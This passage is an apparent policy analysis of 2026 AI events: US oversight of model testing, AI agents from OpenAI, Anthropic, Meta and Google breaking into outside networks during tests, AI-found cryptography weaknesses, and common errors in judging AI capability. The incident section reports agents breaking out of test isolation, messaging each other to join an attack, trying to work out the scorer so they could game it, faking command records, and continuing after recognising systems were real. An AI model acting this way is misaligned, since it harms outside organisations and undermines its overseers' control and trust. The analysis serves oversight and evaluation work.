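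The argument for a classified benchmark does not justify also keeping secret how long a review takes, who chooses the trusted partners or how a company can appeal. Adversaries might learn something from the test questions, but they would learn much less from these details. The White House did not respond to CBS News' repeated requests for comment.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question also matters outside the United States, because UK AISI has provided much of the public evidence on the cyber abilities of American models and depends on their developers for access. Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two criticisms are not independent.

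### CAISI's shrinking public role

CAISI already tested frontier models under agreements with their developers, so it was the natural body to give the public some of this evidence. The order instead gave the central decision to the NSA and left NIST, CAISI's parent agency, in a supporting role. The Atlantic Council describes CAISI as underfunded and without a confirmed director. Its small budget limits how many tests it can build and how many models it can examine. Tests can also quickly become too easy for new models, as UK AISI's Zero Energy did for the Astra models.

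According to Hickok, reports emerged within days of the order that the administration had asked CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. Findings on two Chinese models still came out. In July CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier, and its joint cyber evaluation of Kimi K3 with UK AISI also became public. If CAISI publishes only assessments of Chinese models, Americans can learn how far behind Chinese developers are, but not what their own government has found in the models they use every day.

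In autumn 2026 the government renamed the centre CAISSI. It remained part of the Commerce Department but also reported informally to the White House. The informal reporting could bring test results to senior officials faster, which might have helped in June. It also brings the testers closer to the people who negotiate with companies over releases, and without public reports outsiders cannot check whether that influences the testers' findings.

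The Atlantic Council recommends that the centre lead safety reviews and that the Commerce Department restrict a model only on the basis of the centre's written finding. Under that rule, the decision on Fable 5 would have depended on testers who could examine its safeguards directly. But developers currently choose what to show testers, and a company that expects a test to end in a shutdown has reason to show them less. The Atlantic Council therefore also recommends that the thresholds for review not depend on information companies volunteer.

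## AI agents that broke into outside systems, July to October 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that their models had also entered outside organisations' systems during tests. Until then, governments had judged AI's cyber abilities mostly from simulations such as UK AISI's, whereas these incidents involved real networks whose owners had not agreed to take part.

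### What an incident can show

An incident can show what simulations leave uncertain, such as whether AI agents can get into a live network that people are defending, but it is weak evidence of how often this would happen. Testers choose a task in advance, repeat it and count the results, whereas incidents are unplanned and outsiders usually learn about them from the company responsible.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, including six in which a model entered real systems. At that rate, about one in 23,500, a company making 100,000 similar runs should expect about four. But the rate doesn't show how a model behaves once it encounters a real system, because in most runs it may never have encountered one. Four of the six runs came from a single test, and Anthropic doesn't say how many times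 it ran that test. If it ran the test four times, the model attacked a real company every time, and if it ran it 400 times, the model did so 1% of the time.

Counting incidents across companies is harder still. The OECD hosts a public incident monitor with AI-generated entries that do not represent its official views. Two entries apparently cover the same Meta case, so an analyst who counted entries would count it twice. The OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classifies the case as harm to property, while the OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says that no damage occurred.

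### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI published a detailed account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. On the same day, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published another, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

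OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the test in which models build attacks that exploit known software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They exploited previously unknown flaws, took control of some servers and obtained a limited amount of private data before Hugging Face cut them off. An unreleased research model did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt's summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

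The 700 agents influenced one another's decisions. In one exchange that OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated because the attack seemed unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Other agents read the same messages and refused to take part. The episode is therefore closer to one case than to 700 as evidence of how readily a single agent would attack a stranger's network. The number of agents still matters a great deal for assessing capability, because Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that they could not have reached alone, which a test that runs one agent at a time would miss.

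In July, the usual explanation was that the agents wanted the test answers, which Fortune (2026) reported they were looking for in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI still called looking up solutions a primary driver in its August account. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within four hours of starting to share messages, agents had found a general way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got those answers. It did not, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

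OpenAI describes the same mistake about the scorer, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis. The difference still matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them and were trying to see the scoring rules.

The ExploitGym test was part of the problem. Before the incident, its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of these were probably impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93% came from those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Faulty tasks explain why so many agents got stuck, but an agent at work will also receive impossible requests, and its employer needs it to stop and say so.

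Neither investigation found that the agents set out to harm Hugging Face, but many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on. Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, though more than 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, all of them in small and obvious trials. The evidence about motive comes largely from the agents' written reasoning, which is more informative than behaviour alone, but the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler tampering.

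The investigators also had only six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 very long transcripts. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read much of this material, and could not question the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions. The investigators did not examine its safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation should also trace such behaviour to its causes in training, which could take weeks or months. Unlike air-accident investigators, who do not need an airline's invitation, these investigators needed one from OpenAI, and they acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting them.

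Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that one OpenAI team saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, and that the instructions and software around ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. If the second claim is right, the incident is weak evidence about the public product. But OpenAI made both estimates after it knew what to look for, and the METR researchers' remit did not include checking them.

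### One faulty test at three companies

The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google all came from tests by Irregular, a security firm that AI companies hire to evaluate their models. Its test environment had an internet connection that should not have been there.

| Company | Outside organisations entered | When | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face and other third parties | July | Hugging Face announced the attack, then OpenAI took responsibility |
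| Anthropic | Three | April onwards | Anthropic reviewed its records and announced the result on 30 July |
| Meta | One | Not stated | Meta announced it on 5 August |
| Google | Three | May | Google confirmed it on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked |

After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that they did not establish an industry pattern. Four companies look more like a pattern, but the last three count roughly as one case when estimating how often tests are badly configured. They are more independent as evidence of how models behave in badly configured tests, because each company had trained its own models.

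All three Anthropic models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 looked for a fictional company, found a real one with the same name and broke in. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. It had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

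Only Anthropic's newest model stopped, which the company finds cautiously encouraging. This is very weak evidence of a trend, because the three models were doing different tasks, and if exactly one of them was going to stop, it would be the newest a third of the time by luck alone. The company's argument that these were mostly operational failures is stronger for the runs in which the model believed it was in a simulation than for Opus 4.7's.

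NPR's Huo (2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. Most of the public detail comes from anonymous sources who told The Information that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered the other company's internal environment. Irregular told Reuters that the case involved no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" (*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026).

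Google had known about the event since late July. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that Google thought it did not warrant disclosure, because Gemini did no damage and stopped each time it identified a system as real. Google compared the event to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders who report flaws. The comparison is poor, because a company that runs a bug bounty has invited people to look for flaws. The event was also not the first of its kind, since Anthropic's earliest incidents date to April.

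Google's silence also shows why the number of published incidents is only a minimum. Victims won't necessarily report the incidents that AI companies don't disclose. When Anthropic contacted the organisations its models had entered, the two it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

These three companies' cases provide little new evidence about capability. Anthropic's models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and Gemini guessed one password and found others in public repositories. The Hugging Face attack is much stronger evidence, because the agents combined previously unknown flaws in a real, defended network. But the attack hit only one target, and the attackers had far more computing power than most criminals could afford.

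### From "cannot rule out" to a Critical rating

While OpenAI was investigating the attack, it was also testing GPT-6 Astra, which was not involved in the attack. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest cyber level in the Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

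"Cannot rule out" describes the state of the evidence, so an official who took the announcement to mean "Astra is Critical" would have been claiming more than OpenAI did. If OpenAI treats a model as below Critical only when it is at least 95% sure, for example, the phrase covers any probability above 5% that the model is Critical. OpenAI could use the phrase because of alarming results or because it had done too little testing. That uncertainty can still justify disruptive precautions if the possible damage is large enough, and OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

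On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) made the positive finding. It cited a perfect score on one public benchmark and assessments in which Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. These attacks are good evidence of capability because they are hard to produce by accident. A failure would have been weaker evidence that Astra lacked the capability, since a capable model can fail when testers don't draw out its full ability.

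The published evidence still falls somewhat short of the definition. OpenAI describes two hardened targets, but the first criterion requires "many". Experts led the assessments, so it is unclear how much help the model had. OpenAI may have unpublished evidence. It had mixed incentives, because the rating delayed parts of the release and restricted access to Astra's strongest abilities, but also advertised those abilities.

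OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and Astra's results together as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards. The incident showed that some models would attack outsiders when poorly contained, while Astra's rating concerned what it was able to do. A model is most dangerous if it has both the ability and the inclination to attack outsiders.

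OpenAI turned the incident into a repeatable test to try to measure the inclination. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. UK AISI used a different set-up and got the opposite ranking. The Next Web reported that a pre-release Astra, with its cyber filters off, carried out a simulated attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. OpenAI had been training its models against the behaviour seen in July, so its test may have been too similar to that training to show how Astra would behave elsewhere.

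### The companies' calls to slow down

On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* presents the essay as a response to the break-ins, while TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* connects it with an Anthropic researcher's resignation. The break-ins and the resignation probably both contributed.

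Critics saw self-interest in these calls. A company near the front keeps its lead if everyone slows down together, and large developers can afford resident evaluators more easily than small ones. Companies whose agents had just broken into other people's networks also had a reason to look responsible. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who sells chips to all of them, had the opposite interest. He argued that a company should pause when it loses control of its product, but that the decision should be its own.

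What the companies gave up is better evidence of their sincerity than their public statements. OpenAI had paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, which it says was costly. However, it had just lost control of its agents and needed to repair its systems anyway. Over the summer, outsiders had depended on the companies to learn what had happened, and embedded evaluators would help with that problem whatever the companies' motives.

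One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI also used the term "warning shot". The attack revealed a danger while doing fairly little harm, but one incident is not enough to predict whether the next will be worse or come with any warning.

### How governments read the same summer

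Governments mostly responded with powers and policies they already had, so their responses varied more than the evidence did. President Trump refused to slow development, saying "whoever wins AI, wins!" His administration was already promoting voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409. In early August it told developers that open-weight models would be exempt, according to Reuters, even though nobody can withdraw such a model after release. A group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face breach.

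On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of each company's board. The text shows the influence of the summer's incidents. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its requirement that the controls ensure models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The signatories also accepted that it may later make sense to turn these steps into law.

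The Accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor and no single method of testing. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies and the administration set dates, which CNA (2026) reports:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place |
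| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls, and "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

An auditor might well have caught OpenAI's problem by asking which tests were monitored, since the ExploitGym runs were not. The fault at Irregular would have been easier to miss. Irregular did not sign the Accord, so an auditor would have to follow a company's tests to its suppliers. Outsiders can use the dates to check whether companies have hired auditors, but they will learn little about safety unless someone publishes the findings.

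On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the US also announced a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. In the Hugging Face case, five days passed after the company's announcement without public confirmation of who had attacked it. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, officials there might have suspected a deliberate American attack. Washington could have used such a channel to explain what had happened, but not before 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion, a week after the agents had lost access.

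In Australia, a parliamentary hearing about files from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, drew attention to how citizens' records are protected. The EU sent requests for information. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can formally demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and, since August 2026, fine those that refuse or give misleading answers. The Accord gives the US government no comparable power.

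The British government's 7 September update on AI policy listed no bill on frontier models. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. UK AISI could therefore keep testing models that developers chose to share, but it had no new legal power to make a company report a break-in like Google's.

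## The encryption warnings of November and December 2026

The agents that broke into outside networks that summer used software flaws and weak passwords. In late November 2026, people began to fear that AI would also defeat encryption, which protects data even when someone intercepts it. Two separate sets of findings prompted the alarm, though much of the coverage merged them. Anthropic published one on 30 November, a theoretical attack on encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The other concerns encryption that people use today, and the companies and the US government have kept nearly all of those findings secret.

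### The terms

*Public-key encryption* uses two keys, a public one that anyone can use to scramble a message and a private one that the recipient needs to unscramble it. In RSA, a widely used form, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who could find those primes could work out the private key.

*Post-quantum encryption* runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems that researchers believe even quantum computers cannot solve quickly. It is meant to replace RSA and similar methods, which a large enough quantum computer could break.

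*P versus NP* asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check. Checking a completed Sudoku, for example, is much easier than solving the puzzle. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems have no fast method of solution, which would mean that P ≠ NP.

### Rumours in late November

The speculation began with real results in mathematics. On 20 November, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof, produced with Claude's help, of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. A few days later, OpenAI and Anthropic published competing proofs of an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. In Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, says he feels that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

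A proof that P ≠ NP would not break any encryption, and it would not guarantee that RSA is safe, because factoring could still be one of the easy problems. The opposite result, P = NP, would be the dangerous one, but even that might have no practical use. A "quick" method here is one whose number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. For a 2,048-bit RSA key, a method that took n^10 steps would need 2^110 of them, roughly as many as the best known methods need now.

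On 24 November, Aaronson mentioned rumours that OpenAI, Anthropic or both had a fast way to factor large numbers, which could break RSA. He later struck out the comment and asked people not to cite it as confirmation, according to the Russian report *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026). On 25 November, he wrote that he was "virtually certain" the companies were holding back cryptographic "bombshells", but much less sure what they were. Two days later, he said he had specific information about a coming theoretical breakthrough that would not endanger systems in use, according to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026).

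He turned out to be right about the breakthrough, and broadly right that the companies had unpublished findings. The factoring rumour spread on X, but nobody has confirmed it.

### What Anthropic published on 30 November

Anthropic released four papers on *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptography’s Future Will Be Quantum-Safe. Here’s How It Will Work* (2022) gives a two-dimensional example. Someone who knows that the points (101, 19) and (235, 44) are on a grid can easily find more by adding and subtracting them, but finding one close to (0, 0) is harder. One answer is (2, 1), which is seven times the first point minus three times the second. Nobody knows a fast way to find such a point in hundreds of dimensions, and lattice encryption depends on that difficulty.

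Two US post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use *structured* lattices, which have extra algebraic patterns that make them efficient. One of Anthropic's papers describes a quantum algorithm that exploits these patterns and is *asymptotically* faster than earlier attacks, meaning it is faster once the problem is large enough.

An invented example shows why that may not matter in practice. Suppose the old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps on a structure of size n, and the new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). At n = 256, the new attack needs 2^512 steps and the old one needs 2^128. At n = 4,096, the new attack needs 2^1,728 steps and the old one needs 2^2,048, so the new one is faster, but nobody could carry out either.

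The real standards keep n at 256 and become stronger by adding more blocks of that size. According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, the new method would not come close to breaking their smallest versions even with 2^1000 quantum operations, a 302-digit number. That estimate comes from the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers, some of whom had seen the results on 16 November. Several members specialise in lattices, so they know the subject well but may also hope that lattice cryptography survives. However, other experts can check the estimate because the papers are public.

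The group expects improvements to the attack soon but does not know whether they could ever threaten the real standards. Anthropic said the work lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, a member of the group, told NPR in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the result was no reason to panic about banking. Aaronson was more worried because AI was making mathematical discoveries so quickly. They may agree about the attack itself, since Vaikuntanathan was talking about what it can do now and Aaronson about what might follow.

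### Two official statements on 2 December

Two days later, the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. It wrote that this, together with quantum computing, "presents a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). In a joint statement with the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA also said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

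| | NSA alone | Joint statement |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Owners, operators and vendors of classified and military networks | Industry, other levels of government and the public |
| Danger described | AI discoveries together with quantum computing | AI discoveries |
| Horizon | Includes future decryption of data that adversaries are collecting now | The present |

The joint statement denies only that the threat is both immediate and widespread. It is consistent with an immediate threat to a few systems, or a widespread one some years later. Either could matter to the NSA, which has to protect secrets for decades.

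Suppose an organisation will take five years to replace its encryption, and an adversary will be able to break the old encryption ten years from now. A military plan sent just before the replacement must stay secret for another 20 years, until year 25, so the adversary will be able to read it while it still matters. A password sent the same day and changed a year later will be useless by year six, before the adversary can read it. The NSA gave similar advice in *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023), long before these AI discoveries, so its "significant threat" was partly an old one.

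Readers still had good reasons to be confused. The NSA signed both statements on the same day, and neither specified which encryption was affected. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several methods that are also common on websites and in cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the NSA did not say anyone had broken these methods, and that none were approved for national security systems anyway. Later summaries also simplified the warning. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* attributes the "significant threat" to the AI discoveries and leaves out quantum computing.

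### What the companies confirmed and what they withheld

On 2 December, it was unclear whether the government meant Anthropic's lattice paper, but there were signs that it didn't. The agencies referred to more than one company and to encryption already in use, and the NSA still recommended the lattice standards. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement about separate, unpublished findings, and Anthropic said the government had been referring to these, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*.

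| | Published findings | Undisclosed findings |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic, with an unreleased Claude model | Anthropic and OpenAI separately, with unreleased models |
| Encryption concerned | Post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Some encryption now in use, which the companies have not named |
| Practical danger | None at real key sizes | No immediate threat to the public, according to the companies |
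| Independent public assessment | Yes | No |
| Post-quantum standards | Slightly less long-term confidence | Not affected |

The companies have not said how much easier the weaknesses make an attack, whether an attack would need a quantum computer, or whether both companies found the same weakness. They have also withheld the exact discovery dates, so outsiders cannot place the findings on a trend line and judge whether they were a jump in capability.

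The NSA's guidance is mild evidence against the factoring rumour, because the NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change. By standard estimates, moving from 2,048 bits to 3,072 makes known attacks about 65,000 times harder, but it would make an attack only 3.4 times harder against a factoring method that took n³ steps. But the NSA may just have been repeating its usual recommendation.

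The companies' plans suggest they take the findings seriously. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would move their systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it’s a big deal." AI companies benefit from looking powerful, and Cloudflare sells security services. The expensive change of plan is therefore better evidence than the warnings, though it doesn't show how close anyone is to a working attack.

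### The market reaction

Much of the anxiety in markets was about cryptocurrencies, whose owners authorise payments with public-key signatures, so anyone who could work out a private key could spend the owner's coins. Before the papers came out, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, wrote that he didn't believe the result affected Bitcoin or Ethereum. Mert Mumtaz, who runs an infrastructure company for the cryptocurrency Solana, called the episode a "nothingburger", as The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports.

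Both were talking about the lattice research. Their reassurance, like experts' comments that RSA was unaffected, does not cover the undisclosed findings, which the agencies first mentioned two days later. The government's warning about current encryption also did not mean that Anthropic's lattice attack had become practical.

Technology companies reacted by promising to move faster. Late on 2 December, Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined OpenAI and Anthropic in a statement supporting the government's advice. The next day, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a common form of public-key cryptography, according to the timeline in Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Rumours continued on 4 December, when the investor Martin Shkreli claimed there was a proof that ordinary computers can efficiently solve every problem quantum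 computers can, including factoring. Mark Chen of OpenAI publicly denied it.

### How much to disclose

Someone who finds a flaw in a program can usually tell its maker, wait for a fix and then publish the details. But changing an encryption method across the internet takes years and sometimes requires new equipment, so attackers would have much longer to use anything the companies published. A rival laboratory might also learn from even a short description which problem to give its own models. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*, relaying Axios, describes the difficulty as warning the public without causing panic or helping people who want to misuse AI.

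Secrecy may not last, though. If OpenAI and Anthropic found the same weakness within months of each other, a third laboratory could probably find it too. Defenders therefore need to act while the weakness is still secret, but organisations may not spend money on a danger that nobody will describe.

Silence also encouraged the rumours. On 29 November, Anthropic engineer Steve Weis set off speculation by linking to the review group's new website, and then had to explain that his post was not an announcement. Charles Hoskinson, founder of the cryptocurrency Cardano, posted a *hash* of the paper's title, a code that is easy to calculate from the title but hard to reverse. Because he had not added random text, people could test guesses against the hash, and by the next morning someone had recovered the title. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant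 encryption* (2026) cites experts who told CNN that the lack of information had caused undue panic "online and in boardrooms".

Kobeissi asked why Anthropic had left it to "random folks like me" to reassure cryptocurrency owners. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, puts more of the blame on commentators who would not wait for the disclosure. Kobeissi's criticism seems stronger for the lattice papers, because Anthropic had shared its results two weeks earlier and could have said, without revealing the method, that they posed no practical threat to current systems.

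Doing this is harder for the undisclosed findings. If there were five common methods and officials declared four of them safe, attackers would know which one to study. Officials could still have said on 2 December that these findings were not the lattice attack and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies said both three days later, so they apparently did not consider it too risky.

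### Why the advice to change encryption still holds

The review group recommends continuing the move to post-quantum encryption. Staying with current methods would be worse, because a quantum computer could break them with far fewer resources than the new lattice attack needs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also left its advice unchanged, with high-priority systems due to move by 2031 and the rest by 2035, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*.

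This advice holds however serious the undisclosed findings are, because the companies say the new standards avoid the weakness, and organisations will need protection from quantum computers anyway. People who confused the two stories could easily have concluded that AI had broken the new standards and that there was no point in switching.

The group suggests guarding against later attacks on lattices with *hybrids*, which combine two methods with different mathematical foundations so that an attacker has to break both. If each method had a 10% chance of failing over some period and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1%. The benefit would be smaller if one advance in AI mathematics could defeat both. The group also wants systems in which engineers can replace an encryption method quickly.

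Lattice methods can require sending much more data than current ones. Patton and Schwabe (2025), in *Prepping for post-quantum*, calculate that agreeing on a key takes 2,272 bytes with one version of ML-KEM, compared with 64 for a common current method. A website can usually handle the extra data, but replacing equipment in a power station is harder.

The secret findings do affect how quickly organizations should pay for such changes. A utility deciding whether to replace working equipment in 2027 or 2031, for example, would need to know roughly how soon an attack might become practical. In June, before the warnings, the US government had already set deadlines for its most important systems: 2030 for agreeing on keys and 2031 for signatures. The Paypers, a payments news site, notes that the joint statement contained no new dates. On 30 November, two members of Congress asked for a classified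 briefing from Anthropic, OpenAI and federal officials, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Such a briefing might help Congress decide how much money agencies need, but most private companies would still have to rely on the public statements.

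## Errors that recur across the cases, and decision rules meant to withstand them

In December 2026, managers had to decide how quickly to replace encryption equipment without seeing the findings that made it urgent. Most people in the earlier cases had more to go on, and many of them still misread it. Eight errors account for most of the misreadings:

| Error | Where it appears | Estimate of AI |
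|---|---|---|
| Judging by surprise instead of trend | Market reaction to DeepSeek R1; disappointment with GPT-5 | Too high or too low |
| Taking a test score for real-world ability | 1954 translation demonstration; o3 in December 2024; Amazon's test of Fable 5; the lattice attack | Too high |
| Taking one result for a new trend | Claude Mythos; Kimi K3; GPT-5 | Too high or too low |
| Reading one method's limits as the field's | Lighthill report; stall reports of November 2024 | Too low |
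| Misreading a rival's result or cost | Japan's Fifth Generation project; DeepSeek's $5.6 million | Too high |
| Accepting or dismissing a claim because of who made it | Fable 5 shutdown; GPT-2's record held against Mythos | Too high or too low |
| Taking a weak test for inability | GPT-3 on Word in Context; testing agents one at a time | Too low |
| Keeping a proxy in law after it has stopped predicting | Training-compute thresholds | Too high or too low |

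### How the errors work and how to catch them

People who judge by surprise compare a new result with the last one they remember, so progress they missed in between looks new to them. Investors did this with DeepSeek's training cost, and many users did it with GPT-5. Analysts can avoid this by writing down, before a result arrives, what the trend predicts and what different results would mean. Anyone who had done so before GPT-5 came out would have expected only a small gain so soon after o3-pro. METR (2025) tried a similar approach with the Forecasting Research Institute in a pilot that asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how much acceleration they would expect after various hypothetical test results.

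A test score depends partly on the test conditions, which the developer often chooses, as the Georgetown team did in 1954 and OpenAI did with o3. Analysts can check a score by changing a condition and testing again. Sarma and colleagues describe one such check on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Researchers hid one answer option, and GPT-4 guessed it correctly 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions in training. With Fable 5, officials could have given Amazon's task to other models, as Anthropic later did.

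Some results will be well above any trend by chance. Suppose developers release 12 leading models in a year, and their scores follow a bell curve around a steady trend. There is a 56% chance that at least one will be 1.5 standard deviations or more above the line, and people will talk about that one. A single model, such as Claude Mythos, therefore cannot show that the trend has become steeper. Analysts have to check whether the next few releases, from several companies, stay above the old line.

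Analysts can easily document the limits of a method already in use, but a method still being invented has no track record. Sir James Lighthill was right about hand-written rules, and Ilya Sutskever seems to have been right about pre-training. The mistake was to conclude from such limits that AI as a whole had stalled. Officials should ask what else researchers are trying and how the forecast would change if it worked. In November 2024, this check would have exposed the error immediately, because o1 had been out for two months. It would have helped less in 1973, when learning programs had achieved little, but it would still have supported continuing some basic research.

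News about a rival is usually incomplete and often comes from people seeking funding for a response. Foreign governments reacted to the Fifth Generation project when it was only a plan. Many people mistook the rental cost of DeepSeek's final training run for the full cost of building its model. An analyst can separate what the rival has announced from what it has built and what outsiders have tested, and then use the same accounting for both sides.

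A company's interests affect how likely it is to make a false claim. If a developer would call its model dangerous 90% of the time when it was and 60% of the time when it wasn't, someone who thought the model had a 50% chance of being dangerous should raise that only to 60% after hearing the claim. Giving up revenue would be stronger evidence. If the developer would do that 60% of the time for a dangerous model and 10% of the time for a safe one, that action alone would justify moving from 50% to 86%. Critics who dismissed Mythos because of GPT-2, and officials who took a narrow bypass seriously because of what Anthropic had said in April, both relied too much on the company's reputation. They could have asked what evidence would remain if they did not know who had made the claim. For Mythos, that evidence was UK AISI's tests and software flaws that other companies had confirmed.

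When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to elicit it. Even ten failures in ten attempts are weak evidence of inability, because a model that succeeds 26% of the time would fail all ten about one time in 20. Testers should report the highest success rate consistent with their results and how hard they tried to elicit the ability. They should also vary the set-up, for instance by letting agents work together, as those that attacked Hugging Face did.

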